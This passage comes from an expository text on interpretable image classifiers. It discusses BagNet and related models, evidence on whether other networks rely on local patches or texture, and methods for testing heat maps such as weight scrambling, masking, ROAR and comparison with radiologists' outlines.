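In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) tried to make the inside of a patch easier to understand. Their Proto-BagNet replaces the linear classifier with a comparison to ten learned prototypes, five per class. Each prototype is the feature vector of a real 33 by 33 patch from a training picture. For a new picture, the network measures how similar each patch's features are to each prototype, averages the five highest similarities per prototype and uses these averages as evidence for the prototype's class.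 The user sees the suspicious patch and the training patch it resembles.

The task was to detect drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. An ophthalmologist could describe what each of the five disease prototypes showed. Proto-BagNet classified 96.8% of 498 test scans correctly (about 16 errors), compared with 98.8% for an ordinary BagNet (about 6) and 99.4% for ResNet-50 (about 3). Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the choices they made for interpretability involve a trade-off with accuracy, and that the right balance may depend on the clinical setting.

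An occlusion test confirmed that the network used the patches it displayed. After the researchers masked everything except the five best matches for each prototype, the network separated healthy from diseased scans almost exactly as well as before. When they also masked the matches for one disease prototype, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average.

The test doesn't establish what makes a patch similar to its prototype. Brendel and Bethge had raised this objection to earlier prototype networks, because two patches can have similar features without any similarity a person would recognise. The network could be matching patches to the drusen prototypes by the brightness of the scan or the texture around the deposit, even though the prototypes look convincing.

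### The same last step on other networks

Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, apply BagNet's last step to ordinary networks. SoftCAM removes the pooling and the fully connected layers, computes a score for each class at every cell of the last feature maps, and averages these scores. In a ResNet-50, this only reverses the order of the averaging and the linear classifier, so without a penalty the new network can compute exactly the same function as the old one. The change is larger in VGG-16 because its original fully connected layers can treat positions differently, which the new layers cannot do.

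On retinal photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, the SoftCAM versions were within 1.2 percentage points of the original networks' accuracy, with or without a sparsity penalty. The largest drop was from 95.3% to 94.1%, for ResNet-50 on the X-rays. The SoftCAM version of VGG-16 without the penalty did as well as the original or slightly better on all three tasks.

SoftCAM takes little effort to apply because it leaves the receptive fields unchanged. Its map shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the class score, but a cell can still depend on most of the picture. Djoumessi and Berens list the large receptive fields and coarse maps as limitations because some medical tasks require precision at the level of single lesions.

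Another compromise keeps BagNet's small patches but combines information across them before computing the evidence. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) adds an attention step between BagNet-33's features and its classifier. For grading age-related macular degeneration, a disease with larger lesions, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.8%, compared with 78.2% for a ResNet. For diabetic retinopathy, accuracy hardly changed, from 85.9% to 86.0%.

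The evidence still averages to the class score, but a cell's value no longer depends only on the pixels in its own patch, as it does in BagNet. Attention mixes the features within windows of 10 by 10 cells, and ten neighbouring patches together span 105 pixels. A hot cell may therefore reflect something well outside its patch.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, restrict a vision transformer instead. In their Hindered Transformer (HiT), the patch tokens don't attend to one another. Only the class token collects information from them, and it skips the non-linear layers that would mix that information. The class token's final value is the sum of one contribution from each patch, so applying the linear classifier to each contribution gives a map that adds up to the class score.

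However, these shares depend on one another. Attention weights come from a softmax over all the patches, so a patch that gets more attention leaves less for the rest. Suppose two patches would each add 8 points at full weight, and their attention values before the softmax are both 0. Each gets a weight of 0.5 and adds 4 points. If a change to the second patch raises its attention value to 2, the first patch's weight drops to 0.12 and its contribution to about 1 point, even though the first patch has not changed, whereas in a BagNet its contribution would stay at 4 points.

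HiT loses more accuracy than SoftCAM. Its first answer was correct for 75.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 81.1% and 83.6% for two ordinary transformers of similar size. Jeanneret and colleagues also acknowledge that HiT's map shows where the evidence was but not which features the network used.

Experiments with HiT suggest roughly how much accuracy is lost by keeping the patches isolated. HiT reduces the number of tokens by averaging blocks of 2 by 2, and the map divides the credit for each block equally among its four tokens. Replacing this averaging with a learned 3 by 3 filter raised the accuracy of one version from 65.6% to 75.9% after the same amount of training. But the filter mixes information from neighbouring patches in a way the map can't separate.

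## Whether BagNet's evidence describes other networks

A BagNet map accounts for BagNet's own class score. BagNet-33 is nearly as accurate as VGG-16 on ImageNet, and Brendel and Bethge suggest that many ordinary networks, which have no such map, also classify images at least partly by adding up local evidence. If so, a BagNet map could help explain what a VGG-16 or a ResNet-50 does with the same picture.

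BagNet's accuracy alone shows only that ImageNet photographs contain enough local detail to identify most of the classes. A network with wider receptive fields may still use other information, just as a birdwatcher who can tell most songbirds apart by song alone may still go by the plumage when the bird is in view. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared how BagNets and ordinary networks behave.

### Scores and errors

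Brendel and Bethge first correlated the BagNets' class scores with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They call this only a first hint, because it doesn't show how the networks arrive at their scores. Any two classifiers that are usually right will tend to give high scores to the same classes, so the more accurate BagNets could correlate better for that reason alone.

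They also found that the classes BagNet-33 gets wrong most often are largely the ones that ordinary networks get wrong too. This comparison is coarse, because two networks can each misclassify 10 of the same 50 flamingo pictures without having any errors in common.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared errors picture by picture. Its measure, error consistency, corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two networks are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures. If they instead match on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

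The results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were:

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised pictures | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

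The cue-conflict pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the other four sets, ResNet-50's errors were much closer to the transformer's than to BagNet-9's, even though BagNet-9 is a modified ResNet-50. Changing the training pictures also altered the errors more than switching to VGG-16 did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. High consistency between networks is also not unusual. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that different convolutional networks agree in their errors more than different people do.

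This is evidence against treating BagNet-9 as a stand-in for ResNet-50. However, none of the five sets consists of ordinary photographs, and BagNet-9 has the smallest patches of the three versions, so BagNet-33 might resemble ResNet-50 more closely.

### Scrambled pictures

Moving patches around a picture doesn't change a BagNet's score as long as the patches stay intact. Brendel and Bethge tested whether the same is true of VGG-16 with a texture synthesis algorithm. It creates a new picture that matches the original in how strongly each pair of feature maps responds together, summed over all positions, so the new picture contains much the same details in different places. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these pictures, though people found many of them very hard to recognise.

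VGG-16 evidently depends much less than people do on how the parts of an object are arranged, but the test doesn't show that those parts are as small as BagNet's patches. A cell at the end of VGG-16's fourth block has a receptive field 92 pixels wide, so if the algorithm matches feature maps from that depth, the scrambled picture can preserve details much larger than 33 pixels.

The algorithm doesn't work with ResNet and DenseNet, so there are no comparable figures for them. Brendel and Bethge suggest that stronger interactions between distant image parts might be the reason. Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, often matches the same statistics and also works poorly with ResNet. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) traces this closely related failure to a different cause.

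They traced the problem to residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. These connections produce a few very large responses, so the algorithm copies a few dominant patterns and neglects the rest. Removing the connections from a ResNet-50 greatly improved the results, and adding them to a network resembling VGG ruined them. The same thing happened in networks with random weights, which haven't learned to classify anything. That scrambling fails on ResNet is therefore weak evidence that ResNet uses the arrangement of parts.

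### The interaction test

Brendel and Bethge's third comparison tests the rule by which a network combines evidence. Let ℓ(x) be the class score for picture x, and let each δᵢ be a change to one region, such as greying it out. For a BagNet with patches q pixels wide, and changed regions more than q pixels apart,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ) ]

Changing all the regions at once lowers BagNet's score by the sum of the drops from changing each region alone. This is because no patch overlaps two of the regions, so each change affects different terms of BagNet's average.

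An ordinary network doesn't have to obey this equation. To test how closely such networks do, Brendel and Bethge divided each picture into a grid of squares and selected every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the picture. They replaced these squares with their own average colours, both one at a time and all together, and correlated the two sides of the equation. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more, which is the paper's own evidence that they don't work entirely like a BagNet.

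The sum of the separate drops can correlate highly with the joint drop without equaling it. Suppose a network adds 6 points to one picture's score, and 4 to another's, only if the fish and the hands appear together. Covering either part removes all of these points, so the separate drops sum to 12 and 8, while covering both parts together lowers the scores by 6 and 4. The joint drop is always half the sum, so the correlation is perfect even though neither part adds any points on its own.

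A network can satisfy the equation exactly and still depend on where each part is. For example, if it gives evidence near the top of a picture twice the weight of evidence near the bottom, the separate drops in score still add up to the combined drop, but moving a part changes the score. Calling VGG-16 similar to a BagNet therefore requires both this result and the scrambling result.

### Masking other networks with BagNet's map

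The comparison that bears most directly on heat maps used BagNet's maps to choose which parts of a picture to hide from another network. Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with the highest values, about 13% of the picture, and recorded the average probability that remained for the network's leading class. They did the same with four post hoc methods that computed their maps from the tested network itself. The best of these was always DeepLIFT, which traces how the network's responses differ from those to a reference picture. A lower probability means that the map was better at finding what the network needed:

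| Tested network | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

On three of the four networks, every BagNet's map beats all four post hoc methods, even though it comes from a different network. On VGG-16 the advantage is small, and BagNet-33's map does worse than DeepLIFT's. Grad-CAM wasn't one of the four methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether a BagNet map is a better guide to these networks than their own Grad-CAM maps.

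Even without their other problems, masking tests could show only that the networks depend on many of the same places in an image. The networks could still respond to different properties of those places, or combine them differently. For example, BagNet might respond to a cat's eye by itself, while ResNet-50 responds to the eye only as part of a face. Covering the eye would hurt both networks' performance.

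With BagNet-17's map, the remaining probability was 0.151 for VGG-16 but 0.371 for ResNet-152. Brendel and Bethge take ResNet-152's greater resistance to small masks as another sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. That is a reasonable guess, but a network that only adds up local evidence from more places would also be less affected by masking a few of them.

### The texture debate

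*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and networks classify pictures by shape or by texture. Both assigned one of 16 classes to each of 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For several years, the usual view was that convolutional networks mostly recognise textures.

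The same paper contains evidence that BagNet and ResNet-50 are less alike than they seem on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which makes local texture a poor guide to the class. They then measured top-5 accuracy:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on repainted pictures | Trained and tested on repainted pictures |
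|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

The gap between ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 is 6.5 points on ImageNet and 30.1 points on the repainted pictures. ResNet-50 can learn to use larger structures when the task requires it, and after this training 81% of its cue-conflict answers matched the shape. The similar results on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to the pictures as to the networks. The middle column suggests that even the ordinary ResNet-50 had learned something that BagNet-33 can't get from its patches, although both did badly.

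A preference for texture also differs from reliance on small patches. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain a small shape, such as a beak or a typewriter key. Conversely, Geirhos and colleagues counted pictures of many bottles side by side as "bottle texture", and a single bottle in such a picture could be wider than a patch.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges the cue-conflict test. The test's texture cues also contain colours and pieces of outline, and they fill the background as well as the object, so the texture class covers more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

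Instead of making cues compete, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time and measured the share of the original accuracy that remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape, and a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture:

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
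|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture, and that the older ones rely mostly on local shape. But their figures don't contradict the idea that a basic ResNet-50 works somewhat like a BagNet. Cutting an image into a 6 by 6 grid produces pieces about 37 pixels wide, and only about 3% of all possible 33-pixel patches fit inside one piece. BagNet-33 would therefore lose most of its usual patches too. With the 3 by 3 grid, about 44% of the patches stay intact, and the ResNet-50 also performed much better.

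The experiment's limits make small differences hard to interpret. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges and that some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which could make a network look less dependent on local shape than it is.

ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. So if another network resembles BagNet on ImageNet, that is little reason to expect it to do so on retinal photographs.

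Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They object, among other things, to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new set of pictures with clear examples of one cue or the other, and scored how high each network ranked the correct class among all its classes. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this set, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

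Their test measures what a network can recognise when only one cue is available. Someone reading a heat map wants to know which cue the network uses in an ordinary photograph that contains both, and the test doesn't determine that.

### Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts

A network can ignore texture and still not use an object's overall shape. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) reports that networks known for a strong shape bias did poorly on a test of global structure. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, describes an experiment with silhouettes whose parts were put together wrongly. People recognised far fewer of these "Frankenstein" silhouettes than intact ones, while the networks did about equally well on both. Silhouettes have no surface texture, so the networks were probably using local pieces of outline.

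In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues designed a test that a patch-based classifier should fail. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different animal or object when rearranged, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures. Random guessing among the nine classes would score just over 1%.

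| Network | ImageNet accuracy, first answer | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

ResNet-50 recognised 16.7% of the pairs, three times BagNet-33's result but far below the best transformers. On this test, it is closer to a BagNet than to DINOv2. The two ViT-B/16 networks do almost equally well on ImageNet, but one recognises more than three times as many pairs as the other, so accuracy is not a reliable guide to a network's strategy.

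Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside DINOv2. When they let each patch in a middle block attend only to patches at most one or two away, the score on the anagrams collapsed. When they instead blocked only those short-range connections, the score hardly changed. This is direct evidence that the network's success on these pictures depends on combining distant parts, which BagNet's design rules out. But the pictures are artificial, and the network may rely less on arrangement when a photograph also contains a distinctive texture.

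*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on transformers' internal features to separate objects from their background, and then replaced the textures at random. The classifiers continued to work well for most of the transformers, so the features must contain information about shape. The paper acknowledges that the transformers may also use texture. Their own class scores also may not depend on all the information that a separate classifier can extract from the features.

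### Using a BagNet map for another network

Suppose a BagNet's heat map for a photograph of an angler holding a tench peaks at the fingers around the fish. The map shows that a small patch with fingers contains usable evidence for "tench", which a ResNet-50 could have learned from the same training pictures. The masking results make the fingers a sensible place to start looking, but finding out whether the ResNet-50 relies on them requires an experiment on that network, such as covering the fingers and measuring its score for "tench".

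Even if that experiment succeeds, the amounts on BagNet's map don't apply to other networks. A patch that contributes a hundredth of BagNet's score may contribute much more to the ResNet-50's score when the fish is beside it, and nothing when the fish is absent. A cool area on the map also doesn't mean that the other network doesn't use that area. The outline of a large fish extends over many patches, and a DINOv2 classifier might recognise it even if no single patch provides much evidence.

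BagNet can be more informative about the dataset than about other networks. Brendel and Bethge propose using it to measure how well a task can be solved with patches of a given size. If a BagNet trained on a hospital's X-rays does as well as the hospital's existing network, then the existing network's accuracy is no evidence that it uses anything larger than a patch.

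## How heat maps are tested against the model

BagNet's design guarantees that the numbers on its map were used to compute the class score. Grad-CAM offers a similar guarantee only at the last layer of certain networks. For any other network or layer, researchers have to test the map. They scramble the network's weights, mask parts of the image, compare the map with regions that experts have marked, or set up a case where they know the right answer in advance.

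### Scrambling the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that some heat maps look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained network. An edge detector would draw the outline of a bird whatever the network had learned, even though that outline seems a sensible explanation for "bird".

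One test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, block by block, from the block nearest the class scores back towards the pixels. On the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, this took 17 steps. After each step, Adebayo and colleagues made a new map of the same picture and compared it with the original map. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the rest unchanged.

The other test trains a new network on the training pictures with their labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues did this with pictures of handwritten digits and of clothes. Their networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a method gives the same maps for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps can't reflect any real connection between pictures and labels.

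Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as the weights did, and became more disconnected when the labels were random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. For example, in a network trained to estimate a child's age from the bones in a hand X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually the same with the trained weights as with completely random ones. Guided Grad-CAM's failure is a problem for the original Grad-CAM tests, in which its maps had agreed best with the occlusion maps.

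To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, once with the signs of the values and once without, a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps, and the structural similarity index (SSIM). On SSIM for Inception v3, Grad-CAM was close to the two methods that failed: all three had high similarity scores. The formula suggests why. SSIM compares small windows of two maps, A and B:

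SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

μ is the mean of a window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both windows are blank, only the constants remain and the result is 1, a perfect match. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide, while a cell in the last layer of Inception v3 covers about 37 pixels. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is therefore nearly flat within most windows, and blank wherever the ReLU has set the values to zero. Two such maps can have a high SSIM even if their hot spots are in different places. The high value therefore isn't good evidence that Grad-CAM failed the test, but whether it passed depends on which measure one trusts.

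### Objections to the scrambling tests

Noise has the opposite effect on SSIM. If two windows are grainy and unrelated, with a variance of 0.1 each, and C₂ is 0.0036, the second factor is only 0.02. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps with no covariance get about the lowest possible SSIM. A method could therefore do very well in the test by adding random noise to its maps. Plain gradient maps of ReLU networks already resemble noise, which may account for some of their success.

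Binder and colleagues also object to scrambling from the top down because it leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the score depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong responses also tend to keep outweighing weak ones. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of responses is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights, the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is at most about 3%.

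When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, because the network's residual connections carry responses around the scrambled layer. The heat map should therefore stay similar too, and a method that produced a completely different one would be less faithful to the model.

Grad-CAM has a similar problem. Scrambling only the layers above the last feature maps leaves those feature maps unchanged, so the new Grad-CAM map is a different weighted sum of the same maps. In the two-map example with pooling, the weights for "cat" were 2 and −1, and the Grad-CAM map had 1 in the top left and 0.5 in the bottom right. If scrambling changes the weights to −1 and 2, the map has 1 in the top right and 0.33 in the bottom left. The map changes completely, but a cell where no filter responds would be blank with any weights.

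Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of pictures when a random network's map resembles a trained network's. If a picture shows only a handwritten digit on a black background, a random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. The two maps can then be alike without the method being at fault. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, may produce similar maps for the same reason.

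Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network only had to classify digits as complete or incomplete. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original result may be due more to the tasks than to the method. They didn't test Grad-CAM, and their evidence is mainly example maps. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

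The result can also depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values. The last step of Integrated Gradients, multiplying by the difference from the baseline, imprints the picture on the map. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, a bird remained visible on these maps after several blocks had random weights, so the method would have failed if signs were ignored. When signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began, so the method would have passed.

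Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the input. The SSIM between original and scrambled maps dropped to almost half. For a text classifier, the maps changed thoroughly with or without the multiplication. The samples were small, with about ten pictures for the averages, but the results show that whether a method passes or fails also depends on the network and the data. Grad-CAM also multiplies its gradients by feature maps, which don't change when the upper layers are scrambled.

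### Revised scrambling tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) makes maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of a picture and averages them before comparing, so that grain in the maps affects a method's score less. It also scrambles the weights starting from the layers nearest the pixels. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did noticeably worse on this version, while Guided Backpropagation's results barely changed. The gap in SSIM between the best and the worst method shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

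Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps altogether. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes their entropy, which is zero if all values fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly over all of them. It then scrambles the whole network and measures the relative rise:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The reasoning is that a fully random network gives less definite answers, so its map should become more disordered. If the map's entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5.

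Grad-CAM's ReLU can make this reasoning fail. If the random network's map has no positive cells, the finished map is blank, its entropy is 0 and the score is −1, the lowest possible, even though going from a hot spot to nothing is about as large a change as a map can undergo. It is unclear whether this happened in the experiments. In some settings Grad-CAM did rank slightly below a map of random values, as did SmoothGrad and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

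None of the ten methods was consistently the best across the four combinations of network and data. Their maps all changed to some degree when the network did, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, as passing a yes-or-no test. This agrees with Binder and colleagues' advice to use the test to check whether scrambling affects a map at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

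Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. They made small changes to pictures or networks, which shouldn't affect how a test ranks the methods, and disruptive changes, which should alter the ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the data and the methods compared. The entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74. The revised tests are usually somewhat more reliable, but a narrow lead on either of them is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

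### Why passing is not enough

Mucsányi and colleagues describe the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. A method that fails it can't be explaining the trained network, at least on that task. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, possibly in the wrong way. Grad-CAM maps turned upside down would change just as much when the weights were scrambled, so they would pass too. The ordinary Grad-CAM map for the invented network with an unused bottom row would also change, even though it has a hot spot on a cell that can't affect the score.

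Grad-CAM recently passed this test in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026). The researchers trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs in photographs and used Grad-CAM to check whether it relied on the hand or the background. The maps peaked on the fingers in all eight examples shown, including four with busy backgrounds. When the researchers scrambled the weights in the final stage of the network and the classifier after it, the maps became nearly uniform. Ahmed and Syfullah take this as confirmation that the maps reflect learned weights and not just the edges in the picture.

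That conclusion is reasonable for the weights Ahmed and Syfullah scrambled. But they left the earlier stages unchanged and judged the change by eye, so their check covers less than the full procedure of Adebayo and colleagues. More importantly, it can't show that the network relies on the fingers. A map that marked the fingers while the network used the sleeve could also fade when the last stage became random. Ahmed and Syfullah also ran a test that changes the picture, which is the kind of test the claim about the hand needs.

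### Masking the picture

The wafer study by Jia and colleagues used a deletion test, which removes pixels from hottest to coolest and tracks the probability of the predicted class. An insertion test starts from a fully masked or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. The usual summary of either test is the area under the curve of that probability against the share of pixels removed or restored, from 0 to 1. A good map should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

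For example, suppose a picture has four equal regions, and the probability of "cat" starts at 0.8. If removing the regions in one order lowers it to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the area under the curve is 0.20. If another order gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.45. The first area is smaller because that order removes the most important region earlier.

Ahmed and Syfullah ran both tests on 200 photographs, using a blurred copy of each picture as the masked version:

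| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the random order, so the pixels it marked mattered to this network's predictions. An upside-down map would have passed the scrambling test but probably done badly on this one.

A random order is easy to beat, though, because it blurs scattered pixels across the photograph, while Grad-CAM's order first blurs one connected area that contains the hand. A program that simply finds hands would probably also get a small deletion area without using the classifier. Such a program would fail the scrambling test because its output would never change, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone. A stricter control would be a Grad-CAM map from a different photograph, which has the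 same kind of smooth shape but the wrong position.

The curve depends only on the order of the pixels. A map with values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 for three regions gets the same curve as one with 1, 0.2 and 0.1, so even a perfect result wouldn't confirm the amounts that the colours suggest. A Grad-CAM map doesn't always give a full order either, because the ReLU often sets many cells to zero. The software then has to set the order for removing the tied pixels.

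Grad-CAM explains the class score, but the curve usually tracks the probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. Blurring the hand might lower the probability of one sign by raising the score of another that looks like a closed fist.

### Pictures the network has never seen

Masking part of a photograph has the same weakness as covering tissue with a solid block, because the network may react to the mask itself rather than to the missing evidence. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep the changes mild, but they admit that masking produces partly implausible pictures and that different masking methods give different measurements, as happened in the wafer study.

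In the sign language study, Ahmed and Syfullah also multiplied each photograph by its heat map, which darkens everything outside the hot area. The network's confidence fell by 53.7% on average with Grad-CAM and by 97.4% with Grad-CAM++, whose hot areas are smaller. They infer that the sharper maps leave out context that the network uses. That may be right, but confidence could also have fallen because a few bright fingertips on a black background make a very strange picture, and the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

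Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR uses a heat map method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture, replaces the highest-ranked share with a uniform colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. Because the new network was trained on altered pictures, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, a retrained network still classified more than 60% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, while a network without retraining was almost useless.

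By this standard, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than a random choice of pixels. Some methods that average over noisy copies of a picture did better. Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM.

ROAR avoids the problem of unfamiliar pictures by training a new network on the altered pictures and measuring its accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises tench only by the fingers holding them, and a faithful map marks the fingers in every photograph. Once the fingers are removed, the new network can learn to recognise the fish itself, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the correct map would score poorly. The shape of the removed area can also distort the score, because the new network can learn to recognise a fish from a fish-shaped hole. Innani and colleagues list deletion, insertion and ROAR together as evidence that a highlighted feature influences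 a model's prediction. Deletion and insertion can provide such evidence about the original model, but ROAR mostly measures how much information the marked pixels contain.

The tests differ in what they measure, so it isn't surprising that they disagree. Binder and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the scrambling test but clearly beat three gradient methods on masking. Someone could easily choose a method based on one test and reject it based on the other. Masking has the advantage of testing heat maps on the trained network that people will use, whereas the scrambling test mostly uses networks that nobody would use in practice.

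### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often want to know whether a heat map marks the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested this with seven methods, including Grad-CAM, and three types of network. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists then marked the same X-rays independently. Their agreement with the first two gives a realistic upper limit for the heat maps, because experts don't draw identical outlines.

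One of the two measures was intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The other was the hit rate, which works like the pointing game, with the radiologists also choosing one point each.

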